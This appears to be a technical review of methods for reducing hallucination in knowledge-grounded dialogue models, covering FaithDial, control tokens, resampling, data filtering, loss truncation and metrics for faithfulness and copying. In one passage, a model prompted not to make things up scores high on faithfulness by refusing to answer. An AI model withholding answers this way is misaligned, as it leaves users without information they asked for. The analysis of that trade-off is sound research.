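# Contrastive and truncation-based training against hallucination in dialogue models, and its costs in cooperativeness and abstractiveness

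## Grounded dialogue, hallucination and how responses are judged

In knowledge-grounded dialogue, a program receives a conversation and a piece of writing, usually a sentence or short passage from a reference work, and must write the next response based on that text. The programs are language models, which learn from large bodies of text and write one word or word fragment at a time. They write fluently but often add things that the supplied text does not support, which researchers call hallucinations.

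Between 2020 and 2022, researchers proposed or adapted three training methods to reduce hallucination: control tokens, which signal that a response should be faithful; loss truncation, which skips the training examples with the highest loss; and the InfoNCE loss, which trains a model to distinguish faithful responses from hallucinated ones. Such training can make a model more faithful but worse to talk to, for instance if it recites its source whatever the user asked. Judging the methods therefore requires several measures, all of them imperfect.

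### The task

The input consists of the conversation history, a sequence of utterances $u_1, \dots, u_{n-1}$, and the source knowledge $\mathcal{K}$, one or more sentences on which the response should be based. The output is the next utterance, $u_n$. A working system would also have to find the right source text, but most of this research skips that step and gives the model a passage that a person has already selected.

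*FAITHDIAL* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a response that goes beyond its source. One speaker would love to learn to surf but fears sharks, and asks whether the other speaker surfs. The source knowledge is a single Wikipedia sentence, which defines surfing as a water sport in which a rider travels on the forward or deep face of a moving wave, usually towards the shore. The other speaker, a paid crowd worker in an older dataset, says they absolutely love surfing, calls riding the forward face of a wave "so exhilarating", and asks whether there are many sharks about. Only the forward face of the wave comes from the source. The source doesn't support the claim to love surfing, though the worker may well have been a surfer.

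FaithDial, the dataset the paper introduces, has a different response at the same point. The speaker explains that it is a virtual bot and cannot surf, sympathises about the sharks, and then paraphrases the source's information about waves and the shore.

### Faithfulness and truth

The FaithDial paper gives a formal definition of a faithful response. An utterance $u_n$ is faithful to $\mathcal{K}$ if and only if

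$$\exists\, \Gamma_n \subseteq \mathcal{K},\ \Gamma_n \neq \emptyset, \ \text{such that}\ \Gamma_n \models u_n .$$

The symbol $\models$ stands for logical consequence, which means that if every sentence in $\Gamma_n$ is true, $u_n$ must be true too. The response has to draw on at least one fact.

In practice, the annotators applied the definition only to the information in a response, and they allowed admissions of ignorance, sympathy and follow-up questions around it. A strict reading would rule out FaithDial's own example of a good response, in which the speaker says it is a bot and feels sorry about sharks, because a source about waves entails neither. The definition also doesn't clearly apply to questions, which have no truth value.

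Whether a statement is true does not affect whether it counts as a hallucination. If the bot had added that surfing made its Olympic debut at the Tokyo Games, the addition would be true but still a hallucination, because the source sentence does not mention the Olympics. Likewise, a model that repeats an error in its source is still faithful. In *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021) adopted faithfulness as a more limited goal than truthfulness, suited to documents "that we implicitly trust". They warned that a faithful model given unreliable documents could do harm.

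Annotators need finer labels than faithful and unfaithful. *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) introduced BEGIN, a benchmark of about 12,000 model-written responses that annotators sorted as fully supported by the source, not fully supported, or generic. Generic responses, such as "Hello there!", convey no information and would fit almost anywhere. They have their own category because admitting a lack of knowledge should not be labelled the same way as making things up.

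Later annotation schemes add two more labels. A partial hallucination mixes supported and unsupported content, as the first surfing response does. An uncooperative response is entirely supported but fails as conversation. In one example from Wizard of Wikipedia, the older dataset behind the surfing exchange, a person says they cannot find a job, wonders about retraining as a counsellor, and asks what the other speaker does. The other speaker replies with a definition of marketing, which is fully supported by the source but useless as an answer.

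### Log loss, and why models copy bad examples

To build a grounded dialogue model, researchers usually take a general language model and train it further on recorded conversations. For each turn the data contain a reference response, the one a human actually wrote, and training raises the probability that the model gives to it. The quantity that training pushes down is the log loss. In the form that Rashkin and colleagues use, it is

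$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x, e),$$

where $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens (words or word fragments) of the reference response, $y_{<i}$ are the tokens before the $i$-th, $x$ is the conversation history and $e$ is the source knowledge. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 contributes 0.69 to the sum. At probability 0.01 the contribution is 4.6, and at zero it is infinite.

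The formula does not measure whether $y$ follows from $e$. If the reference includes a claim to love surfing, the loss falls as the model becomes more likely to generate that claim.

Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, explain why training on average log loss leads a model to copy its human references, faults included. Minimising this loss amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution of outputs lies from that of the references. The best possible model by this measure produces each kind of response as often as the references do. Suppose that 70% of the reference responses to questions like "Do you surf?" invent a hobby. If $q$ is the model's probability of inventing one, its average loss on that choice is $-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$, which reaches its minimum of 0.61 at $q = 0.7$.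 A model that invented hobbies less often, with $q = 0.1$, would have a loss of 1.64, so training would move it back towards invention.

Because the loss has no upper limit, rare bad examples can also have a large effect. Kang and Hashimoto illustrate this by fitting a single bell curve to data with a main cluster and a stray one. The curve with the lowest log loss stretches to cover both and peaks between them, where there are hardly any data. They also give an example from real text, a news headline that includes "Thursday" although the article extract paired with it gives no day. A model that learns to predict the word there will make up dates elsewhere.

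### Wizard of Wikipedia

How much this matters depends on how faulty the references are, and for several years most references came from *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018). This dataset was collected by pairing crowd workers for conversations on 1,365 topics, from Gouda cheese to Arnold Schwarzenegger. One worker played a curious apprentice. The other, the wizard, saw passages that a search system had retrieved from Wikipedia, clicked on the sentence most relevant to the next response, and then wrote it. The dataset contains 22,311 dialogues with about 202,000 turns.

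The instructions told wizards to present knowledge in a fun and engaging way rather than simply parrot it. Wizards could also choose no sentence. They talked about themselves, as people do in conversation. Rashkin and colleagues found first-person language in 44% of the wizard responses in the training data, and an automatic classifier judged only 23% of the responses to follow from the chosen sentence. This suited the dataset's original purpose, which was engaging and knowledgeable chat, but it became a defect when researchers wanted models that tell users only what the source supports.

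For *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) had two linguists label 200 randomly chosen reference responses from Wizard of Wikipedia's training set. The linguists judged 19.7% fully hallucinated and 42.3% partly hallucinated, a total of 62.0%. Crowd workers labelled another 4,000 and found 74.4% hallucinated. About half of the hallucinations were opinions, feelings and personal experience, which the annotation scheme calls disclosure. Unsupported factual claims were also common. The linguists found similar rates in two similar datasets, 66.5% in CMU-DoG, which consists of conversations about films, and 63.9% in TopicalChat. A later, larger audit for FaithDial found that 71.4% of Wizard of Wikipedia's responses were hallucinated, 20.9% were faithful, and the rest were generic or uncooperative.

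### Models that hallucinate more than their data

The origins study also tested whether trained models produce a higher share of hallucinated responses than the data contains. It trained three models on each dataset, and the same two linguists labelled 200 test responses from each trained model. The models were GPT-2, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI; DoHA, a dialogue model that attends separately to the source and to the history; and CTRL, which is GPT-2 with control tokens. The table gives the percentage of responses with any hallucinated content.

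| | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 62.0 | 66.5 | 63.9 |
| GPT-2 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 79.0 |
| DoHA | 68.5 | 72.5 | 78.0 |
| CTRL | 36.0 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

GPT-2 hallucinated more often than the human references on all three datasets, by 15 to 19 percentage points. The 19.2-point rise on Wizard of Wikipedia combines full and partial hallucination, although the paper's text describes it as a rise in full hallucination. Full hallucination alone rose from 19.7% in the human references to 66.0% in GPT-2's responses, which mixed invention with sourced fact much less often.

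The evidence that models amplify hallucination is solid for GPT-2 and weaker for DoHA. With 200 responses on each side, DoHA's 6.5-point excess on Wizard of Wikipedia could be due to chance. The human responses also came from the training portion of the data, while the model responses came from the test portion. If the larger audits' figures of 71% to 74% for the human references are more accurate, GPT-2's excess shrinks to between 7 and 10 points, although different people did the labelling. CTRL did not amplify hallucination on Wizard of Wikipedia, but it was less cooperative.

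Dziri and colleagues suggest several causes of hallucination without testing them. One is log loss, and another is picking words partly at random when generating text, which can lead a model away from a well-supported response to which it assigns the highest probability. A third is exposure bias. In training the model always continues from human-written words, but in use it continues from its own, so early mistakes can lead to later ones.

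### How workers made FaithDial

One way to fix hallucinated reference responses is to rewrite them. For FaithDial, paid crowd workers edited 5,649 Wizard of Wikipedia dialogues, including all the suitable ones in the validation and test portions and 44% of those in the training portion. Editing was quicker than writing new dialogues. It also produced two versions of many turns, one hallucinated and one faithful, which a contrastive training method can use.

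Workers first labelled each wizard response and then edited it according to the label. They replaced the unsupported parts of hallucinated responses with content the source supported, added content from the source to generic responses, and rewrote uncooperative ones to fit the conversation. They were not allowed to copy stretches of the source, and automatic checks enforced this. The wizard now had to speak as a bot, without claiming to have hobbies or a childhood. When the source did not contain the answer, the wizard had to say it did not know and continue with something the source did contain.

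Such admissions are frequent. A linguist found that 48% of a sample of 45 dialogues contained at least one question that could not be answered from the source. Half of the fallback responses were replies to factual questions about the topic, 30% to personal questions and 20% to requests for an opinion.

In all, workers changed 84.7% of the wizard's responses. They also changed 28.1% of the other speaker's, because a remark may no longer fit after the response before it is edited. In the surfing dialogue, the original next remark asked where the wizard liked to surf, which made no sense once the wizard was a bot, so a worker replaced it with a question about waves outside the ocean. The wizard's original response to that turn mentions a "hidden cove near me" and places good surfing waves mainly in the Pacific. The source places them mainly in the ocean, so adding "Pacific" made the sentence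 unsupported.

Three new workers then judged 500 edited responses, and by majority vote 94.4% were faithful. The faithful responses are also more varied than those in the original data, where 98.9% only state information. In FaithDial, many also ask a question or acknowledge what the other person has just said. The edited responses show that people can be both faithful and conversational when told to be. Whether a model trained on them learns to be both has to be measured separately.

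### Automatic measures of faithfulness

The FaithDial critic is a classifier that predicts whether a response is faithful to its source. Its training data came from the editing work, with 14,000 hallucinated Wizard of Wikipedia responses as bad examples and 20,000 responses as good ones, which were either faithful originals or edited versions. A dialogue model's score is the percentage of its responses that the critic flags as unfaithful, so lower is better.

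The critic correctly classified 86.5% of held-out examples of the same kind. On BEGIN, whose responses come from models, its accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 61.1% for a classifier trained on a general collection of inference examples. The critic is harder to trust on models trained on FaithDial, because many of the good examples it learned from come from the same editors and use the same bot persona, and a classifier can learn to recognise writing style instead of support from a source. When Dziri and colleagues trained T5, a language model from Google, on FaithDial, the critic flagged 4.3% of the model's responses, while human raters found hallucination in 23.2% of a sample.

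*Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) uses questions to check a response against its source. A program marks the names and noun phrases in the response, and for each phrase a question-writing model generates a question that the phrase answers. A question-answering model then looks for the answer in the source. If the two answers match word for word, the question scores 1. If they differ, an inference model compares them, so that "LA" and "Los Angeles" can still count as a match. Entailment scores 1, contradiction scores 0, and an undecided case is scored by the words the answers share. A question with no answer in the source scores 0. The response's score is the average over all questions, and higher is better.

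With a cut-off at 0.5, Q² agreed with human labels on 77.3% of responses, compared with 65.3% for an inference model that judged the whole response at once. However, to avoid penalising chit-chat, Q² discards questions whose subject is "I" or "you", which would include any question about the speaker's own love of surfing. This may partly explain why its scores differ so little between models trained on the two datasets. T5 scored 75.2 after training on Wizard of Wikipedia and 79.5 after training on FaithDial, while the share of responses that human raters called hallucinated fell from 55.8% to 23.2%. The FaithDial paper suggests that Q² may handle partial hallucinations badly.

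The simplest measure is word overlap. Precision is the share of the response's words that also occur in the source, recall is the share of the source's words that occur in the response, and F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$. Some papers compute F1 against the reference response, but to measure faithfulness, the response is compared with the source. F1 is ambiguous even within the FaithDial paper, which marks higher F1 as better in its results table but treats a low F1 as a welcome sign of rewording in its discussion. Overlap can also be high when a response is wrong. One of the erroneous responses that Honovich and colleagues collected calls coffee "very acidic" where the source has "slightly acidic", and almost every word matches.

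BEGIN was built to expose this sort of failure. Dziri and colleagues tested eight kinds of metric on it and found that the metrics tend to give low scores to supported responses written in new words and high scores to unsupported responses that reuse the source's words. A training method that makes a model copy more will therefore score better on such metrics than it should.

Large language models now do much of the judging, and the standard has changed with them. *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026) uses Anthropic's Claude to judge responses on FaithDial, with a prompt that accepts support from the conversation history as well as from the source. The prompt also counts broken or repetitive text as hallucination. A hallucination rate reported in 2026 may therefore not measure the same thing as one reported in 2022, even on the same test set.

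Two automatic judges can also give very different scores to the same text. In *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, Yang, Si and Lin (2025) ran Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on FaithDial and scored its responses with two judges, both of which give higher scores to more faithful responses. One gave 28.5 and the other 86.9. Yet the two judges mostly agreed on the ranking of the eleven text generation methods in the study, including which came first and which came last. Such scores seem suitable for ranking systems within one study, but not for measuring how often a system hallucinates.

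### Measuring copying

Abstractiveness, the conveying of a source in new words, has its own measures. Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, devised two of them for news summaries, and dialogue researchers borrowed both. A program goes through the response $S$ from left to right. At each position it looks for the longest run of words that also appears as a run in the source $A$, marks that run as a copied fragment, and continues after it. Where there is no match it counts the word as new. With $\mathcal{F}(A,S)$ for the set of fragments and $|f|$ for the length of a fragment in words,

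$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f \in \mathcal{F}(A,S)} |f|, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f \in \mathcal{F}(A,S)} |f|^2 .$$

Coverage is the share of words that are copied. Density squares the lengths, and so rises steeply when the copied words stand together.

One ten-word response based on the Wikipedia sentence on surfing is "Surfing is balancing on the forward or deep face, basically." It copies one span of six words ("on the forward or deep face") and one of two ("Surfing is"), so its coverage is $(6+2)/10 = 0.8$ and its density is $(36+4)/10 = 4.0$. Another response is "Towards shore the rider rides a face, usually standing upright." Eight of its ten words also occur in the source, but no two of them appear next to each other there in the same order. Coverage is again 0.8, but density drops to $8/10 = 0.8$. Neither number measures faithfulness. The second response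 is unfaithful because nothing in the source supports "standing upright".

Density depends on length. A response that copies a 27-word source sentence and adds nothing has a density of 27, which no shorter response can reach, so comparisons are fairest between responses of similar length. FaithDial and Wizard of Wikipedia have similar coverage, but density is consistently low in FaithDial and often high in Wizard of Wikipedia, as one would expect from FaithDial's ban on copying.

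### What human raters score

A model can score perfectly on faithfulness by saying nothing. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) studied how models answer questions about long documents. When ChatGPT-5-mini was prompted not to make things up, it scored high on faithfulness in exactly the conditions where it failed to find the answers, because it was refusing to answer. The study recommends interpreting faithfulness scores only alongside a measure of whether the model extracts the information it should. In dialogue, ratings of helpfulness and conversational quality serve the same purpose.

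FaithDial's human evaluation follows a two-stage procedure from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). Raters first decide whether they can understand the response without seeing the source, and then whether the source supports it. If a response passes both stages, they score it from 1 to 4 on cooperativeness, engagingness and abstractiveness. A cooperative response is coherent with the previous turn and is not misleading or unhelpful. An engaging one prompts a further reply and moves the conversation forward, and an abstractive one reuses information from the source in a novel way. Three people rated each of 200 responses per model, and their agreement was good.

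Only faithful responses receive scores for cooperativeness and abstractiveness, so each model's average covers a different share of its output. T5 trained on Wizard of Wikipedia averaged 2.97 for cooperativeness, but this excludes more than half of its responses, which were hallucinated and whose cooperativeness is unknown. A control-token model has a published average of 0.92 for abstractiveness, which is impossible on the stated scale because the minimum is 1. Either the scale or the averaging must have differed from the description.

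Other studies measure quality differently from FaithDial. Rashkin and colleagues had raters score every response, faithful or not, from 1 to 5. Their nearest equivalent to cooperativeness is relevance, meaning whether the response is a natural reply to the previous utterance, and they have no rating for abstractiveness. The origins study only labels supported responses as cooperative or not. Dinan and colleagues asked people to rate how much they had liked a whole conversation, also from 1 to 5, and called this engagingness. A score of 3.6 is close to the top of FaithDial's scale but well below the top of the two 1-to-5 scales.

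## Control tokens that ask for a faithful response

Training with control tokens keeps the faulty references in the data but labels them. Each training example has tags that describe features of the human response, such as whether it uses the word "I", and the model learns what responses with each tag look like. When the system talks to users, it always gives the model the tags that go with faithful responses.

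Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, popularised the technique with a language model of 1.63 billion parameters. Each stretch of its training text began with a code for where the text came from, such as Wikipedia or Amazon reviews. Given the opening words "A knife" and the code for horror stories, the model wrote about a scream and a spider. With the code for reviews, it wrote that the knife does its job well and gave it a rating of 4.0. (The CTRL in the table of hallucination rates above is a different model.)

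Faithfulness has to be estimated, unlike a text's origin, which is usually known. Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, estimated it for one-sentence biographies written from tables of facts. Each training example received one of five tags for its degree of hallucination, and the trained model was always given the lowest tag when generating text. Rashkin and colleagues applied the idea to dialogue the following year.

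### Labelling the responses

Rashkin and colleagues ran three automatic checks on each of the 73,571 wizard responses in their training data from Wizard of Wikipedia:

- **Objective voice.** A word list detects first-person singular pronouns, and the response gets a tag for having them or not.
- **Lexical precision.** A program computes word-overlap precision against the source, as defined earlier, and tags each third of the responses as high, medium or low.
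- **Entailment.** A classifier trained on a general collection of sentence pairs predicts whether the source entails the response. Contradictions and undecided cases share a single "not entailed" tag.

The surfer who absolutely loves surfing would be tagged as first-person and, if the classifier works, not entailed. The tags go in front of the source and the conversation history, and the loss becomes

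$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x, e, c),$$

where $c$ stands for the tags and everything else is as before.

Without tags, as the earlier example showed, a model learns to invent hobbies as often as its references do. With tags, if every response that invents a hobby contains the word "I" and no other response does, a model minimizes its loss by always inventing a hobby after the first-person tag and never after the other one. It still learns to invent hobbies from the bad references, but only after a tag that the program will never supply in use.

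Real tags can mark an invented response as faithful. An invented fact about the Pacific Ocean contains no "I" and may share most of its words with the source. The model will learn to reproduce such inventions in whatever proportion they appear under the faithful tags.

### Resampling

Rashkin and colleagues also applied the same checks after training. In controlled resampling, the model writes a response and the program checks it for high lexical precision, predicted entailment and the absence of first-person words. If the response fails any check, the model writes another, up to a limit of ten, which the paper calls arbitrary. This needs no retraining, so it suits a model that a developer can't modify, but it can take ten times as much computation per reply.

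Resampling also depends on the model producing an acceptable response now and then. A model that passed the checks one time in six, whatever the conversation, would succeed within ten tries 84% of the time. On the test set, resampling alone raised T5's predicted entailment from 45.1% to 74.7%, compared with 89.0% for control tokens. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that an uncontrolled model often fails to find a satisfactory response before the tries run out. Their sampling settings may have contributed, since they restricted the model to its most likely words, which makes repeated tries more similar.

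### What each token does

To separate the effects of the tokens, Rashkin and colleagues trained models with one kind of token at a time. The table gives percentages for T5 on the development set.

| Tokens | Responses without first person | Lexical precision | Predicted entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 63.9 | 44.4 |
| No first person | 99.4 | 70.7 | 65.1 |
| High precision | 63.3 | 76.1 | 60.7 |
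| Entailed | 80.3 | 77.7 | 80.0 |
| All three | 99.9 | 84.2 | 89.4 |

Each token improves every measure, and all three together do best. GPT-2 shows the same pattern with lower scores, and its predicted entailment rises from 34.9% to 72.3%. Combining tokens can also prevent errors that a single token allows. When a user mentioned a tough childhood as a redhead, T5 with only the high-precision token replied "i have a red hair" and added the source's statistic about how common red hair is. With all three tokens, T5 no longer claimed to have red hair, but it also didn't acknowledge the user, because it only repeated the source sentence.

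These scores overstate the method's benefit, because the same classifier labelled the training data and measured entailment. A model could learn to score well on the classifier without becoming more faithful, so the human ratings are better evidence.

### Human ratings

Three people rated each of 100 test responses per model on a scale from 1 to 5. Average fluency was 4.99 or 5.00 for every version of T5. The other averages were as follows.

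| T5 version | Relevance | Faithfulness | Objectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 4.84 | 3.66 | 2.82 |
| Control tokens | 4.66 | 4.64 | 4.53 |
| Resampling | 4.77 | 4.14 | 3.82 |
| Both | 4.82 | 4.42 | 4.30 |

Control tokens raised faithfulness by almost one point and objectivity by 1.7. Relevance fell by 0.18, a small but statistically significant drop at the 5% level. Adding resampling restored almost all of the lost relevance but lost some of the gain in faithfulness.

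It is unclear why resampling would restore relevance, since none of its three checks uses the conversation. With 100 responses per model, the recovery could be due to chance. The fall in faithfulness is also odd, because predicted entailment rose from 89.0% to 94.0%. However, resampling discards responses that the classifier rejects, so the classifier's score is bound to rise whether or not people find the remaining responses more faithful.

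The gain in faithfulness is well established. In a later study of attribution, Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge about 200 responses per system, each following a user's question. The annotators judged 92.4% of responses fully supported for T5 with both control tokens and resampling, against 39.8% for plain T5 and 15.6% for the human references. They did not rate relevance. On BEGIN, Dziri and colleagues found unsupported information in 30.8% of responses from T5 with control tokens, compared with 70% across all four models. This result is weaker than the 92.4% support rate, but BEGIN also covers two datasets with much longer sources, and its models sampled words more freely.

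The downside looks much larger in the origins study by Dziri and colleagues. Its two linguists classed 3.6% of GPT-2's responses on Wizard of Wikipedia as uncooperative without control tokens and 42.0% with them. Most of the uncooperative responses copied large chunks of the source or all of it. The share of responses that were both supported and cooperative rose only from 11.7% to 19.5%, still below the 24.1% for the human references. So most of the responses that the tokens made faithful were uncooperative. On CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, the uncooperative share rose from about 5% to 17.0% and 20.7% respectively.

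These figures are hard to reconcile with an average relevance of 4.66 out of 5. Even if raters had given 42% of the responses a 4 and the rest a 5, the average would have been only 4.58. The studies used different models, and Dziri and colleagues had to write their own implementation because the original code was not public. The linguists may also have been stricter. Both studies find a drawback, but its size is uncertain.

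### Where the cost comes from

Rashkin and colleagues compared their automatic measures with the human ratings, response by response. Lexical precision had a correlation of 0.83 with rated faithfulness and 0.05 with relevance. Predicted entailment had correlations of 0.68 and 0.01. The properties that the tokens encode are therefore much more closely related to whether a response is faithful than to whether it suits the conversation, with which they have almost no correlation.

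A correlation near zero also means that copying doesn't by itself make a reply irrelevant, although most relevance ratings were close to 5, which would hide a weak relationship. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether curry is a spice, a dish or both. Plain T5's reply is that curry is a spice, which the source does not support. The reply from T5 with tokens is nearly copied from the source, and it happens to answer the question by describing curry as an umbrella term for a number of dishes from the Indian subcontinent.

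A response can earn the faithful tags by copying from the source even when it is uncooperative. In the example described earlier, a person who cannot find a job receives a definition of marketing. About 69% of the words in that definition occur in the source, compared with an average of 43% in the training data, and it contains no "I". It would probably earn all three faithful tags, and a model trained on it would learn to associate those tags with such replies.

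The entailment tag seems to encourage copying too, although it was meant to capture meaning. In the ablation it raised lexical precision to 77.7%, slightly more than the precision token did. This may be because the bias towards copied wording found in the BEGIN tests makes faithful paraphrases more likely to be tagged "not entailed".

Three of the paper's examples show how this affects a conversation. In the first, a speaker has said they ride a unicycle, and the user replies that they have no sense of balance and find even a bicycle hard. According to the source, in recent years people have also used unicycles for activities similar to mountain biking or trials. GPT-2 with tokens drops "in recent years" and repeats the other thirteen words. Its response has a coverage of 1 and a density of 13 on the copying measures introduced earlier. Plain GPT-2 produces an expression of understanding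 and the question "what about you?", which is friendlier but conveys nothing from the source.

In the second, the conversation has turned to the perfume Chanel No. 5 and the chemist who developed it, and the user asks when he made it. According to the source, Chanel felt the time was right for a scent that would speak to the spirit of the 1920s. Plain T5 answers, "he was making it in the 1920s." With control tokens, T5 repeats all 27 words of the source, so the user has to find the date. Only three of the seven words in the short answer occur in the source, for a precision of 0.43, while the copied text scores 1. The short answer also requires a small inference, since the source mentions the spirit of the 1920s but doesn't give a date of manufacture. Pushing a model toward high precision can therefore discourage such answers.

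The third example is a failure of reasoning. A user asks whether the boxer George Foreman invented the grill that bears his name. According to the source, Michael Boehm of Batavia, Illinois, created the concept. GPT-2 with tokens replies, "yes, he did it by michael boehm of batavia, illinois", and plain GPT-2 makes much the same mistake. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that a better answer would be "No, it was Michael Boehm." Three of its five words come from the source, as do six of the ten words in the wrong answer, so both have a lexical precision of 0.6 and the tag cannot distinguish them. The only version of GPT-2 to answer no used resampling without tokens, but a single example can't show that resampling helps with such questions.

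Models trained with control tokens also don't learn to reply that the source has no answer. When asked which countries have their own version of *Dancing with the Stars*, T5 with control tokens replied "british, uk, england, and japan," although the source mentions only the British original.

### Labels that allow rewording

If copying comes from the labels, a different label might reduce it. Filippova compared two labels. The first is the share of words in a reference that do not occur in the source, which is one minus lexical precision. The second uses two language models trained on the same references, only one of which sees the source. If the model that sees the source mispredicts a word and the other model gives that word a higher probability, the source probably doesn't support the word. The score is the share of such words in the reference.

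The two scores differ on paraphrase and inference. One biography calls a man a Yugoslav footballer and manager. His table has no entry for occupation, but it lists his clubs and the years he spent as a manager. The description is a bad hallucination by the word-overlap score, but its two-model score is zero.

Raters judged 200 outputs from each system. Without tags, 51% of the sentences were faithful, and they covered 4.5 table entries on average. Overlap tags raised faithfulness to 76% but reduced coverage to 4.3. Two-model tags raised faithfulness to 66% and left coverage at 4.5. Most of the difference in faithfulness between the two kinds of tags comes from sentences that raters called "mostly faithful", often because they contained reasonable inferences. When those sentences count as faithful, the figures are 82% with overlap tags and 80% with two-model tags. Using tags that allow rewording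 therefore sacrificed little faithfulness in this task, but the task was to write biographies from tables, so there was no user whose question could go unanswered.

### Tokens or a smaller, cleaner training set

A simpler remedy is to discard the bad examples. Rashkin and colleagues argue against this in their main text because it would exclude a large part of the data. In an appendix, they report trying it. They kept only the responses that passed all three checks, about 12,000 or 16% of the total, and trained T5 on those without control tokens.

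The filtered model did about as well, with predicted entailment of 91.9% on topics that appear in the training data and 91.5% on new ones. The paper compares this with its full system, which uses both tokens and resampling and reached 94.0% and 94.4%. But the filtered model had no resampling, so the fairer comparison is with tokens alone, which reached 89.0% and 89.8%. The filtered model is slightly ahead of tokens alone on both entailment and lexical precision. No one rated its responses for relevance, but it probably loses a similar amount, since it was trained on the same kind of response that the faithful tags pick out.

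This result makes sense because, under the faithful tags, the loss trains the model to match exactly the examples that the filter would keep. With unlimited data and capacity, control tokens and filtering would therefore produce the same responses. Tokens can only do better through what the model learns from the other 84% of the data. T5 had already learned to write English from a very large corpus, and 12,000 examples were apparently enough to teach it the task.

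Rashkin and colleagues reply that control tokens keep several styles available. A developer can change the tokens to get chattier responses from the same model, which isn't possible with the filtered model. This helps a product with more than one use, but not a system like theirs that always sets the tokens to their faithful values.

Filtering works less well when a model has more left to learn. Filippova trained a network from scratch, and using only the cleanest 20% of the biographies cut its score for overlap with the references from 41.0 to 31.9. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, also trained from scratch and compared filtering with tags that mark each sentence or line as good or bad. Both methods greatly reduced unwanted output such as insults and personal data, but on two of the three tasks filtering harmed general ability more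 than any other method they tried. *Introspective X Training* (2026) similarly reports that at larger scale, a model restricted to the best data eventually runs out of it and overfits. Inoculation prompting, which *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) discusses alongside control codes, is a current practice related to tagging bad data. Developers add a prompt during training that accounts for an unwanted behaviour, so that the model is less inclined to show it when the prompt is absent.

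Training on unfaithful answers can also help. In *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to write paragraph-length answers from supplied documents. They generated unfaithful answers by disabling the parts of the model that retrieve information from its input, then trained on both faithful and unfaithful answers, using one control token for each kind. An automatic checker found 80.0% of the smaller model's statements supported, compared with 73.0% when it trained on faithful answers alone. For the larger model, the figures were 80.4% and 74.4%.

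Control tokens clearly outperformed clean data here, unlike in Rashkin and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that the bad answers resembled the model's own mistakes. The gains were marginal when Huang and colleagues instead created bad answers by swapping names or relations. In Wizard of Wikipedia, by contrast, a response with the unfaithful tags is often small talk, so a model learns little from it about how to report a source correctly.

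The evidence on whether control tokens make answers less complete is mixed. Huang and colleagues measured the share of a human answer's claims that the model also made on only one dataset, where it fell from 47.9% to 43.1% for the smaller model and barely changed for the larger one. Their full system uses both tokens when writing. At each step it scores possible next words under each token, then raises the words that score higher under the faithful token and lowers those that score higher under the unfaithful one. With the larger model, human raters found 87.5% of this system's answers fully supported, against 76.8% after training on good answers alone, and completeness rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5. The study didn't measure copying. Its bad answers came from a model with its copying mechanism disabled, so training with the faithful token may still have led the model to stay close to the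 source's wording.

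## Loss truncation: ignoring the training examples a model finds hardest

After a period of ordinary training, loss truncation skips the examples to which the model gives the lowest probability, on the assumption that these are the ones with invented content. Unlike control tokens and filtering, it doesn't need a program to check each reference response against its source. Kang and Hashimoto tested the method mainly on news headlines. They also gave a mathematical argument for it, starting from a distance measure that is less sensitive than log loss to rare bad examples.

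### Total variation distance

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which training on log loss minimises, is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\hat p)=\sum_y p_{\text{ref}}(y)\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\hat p(y)},$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability that a person would write $y$ in a given context and $\hat p(y)$ is the model's probability for it. If the model gives zero probability to anything that people write, the divergence is infinite, however rarely they write it.

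The total variation (TV) distance between the same two distributions is

$$|\hat p-p_{\text{ref}}|_{TV}=\frac12\sum_y\left|p_{\text{ref}}(y)-\hat p(y)\right| = 1-\sum_y\min\left(p_{\text{ref}}(y),\hat p(y)\right).$$

The second form is one minus the overlap of the distributions. TV lies between 0 and 1. If people write a response 1% of the time and the model never produces it, the overlap falls by at most 0.01.

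TV also measures how easily a judge can tell the model's text from human text. Suppose the judge sees either a human response or a model response, with equal probability. The best possible judge, who knows both distributions, guesses the source wrongly with probability $(1-TV)/2$. At a TV of 0.1 that is 45% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

In the earlier bell-curve example, the curve with the lowest log loss peaks between the main cluster and the stray one. If the stray cluster holds 20% of the data, a curve that matches the main cluster exactly has an overlap of about 0.8 and a TV of about 0.2. Moving it towards the stray cluster loses more overlap than it gains, so the curve with the lowest TV stays on the main cluster.

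*Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (Ji, Ke and colleagues, 2023) compares how strongly KL and TV push a model towards a single reference response. The push is proportional to $1/\hat p(y)$ for KL and to $1/p_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for TV, where it drops to zero once the model gives the response a higher probability than people do. If people write a response with probability 0.1 and the model gives it 0.001, the factor is 1,000 for KL and 10 for TV.

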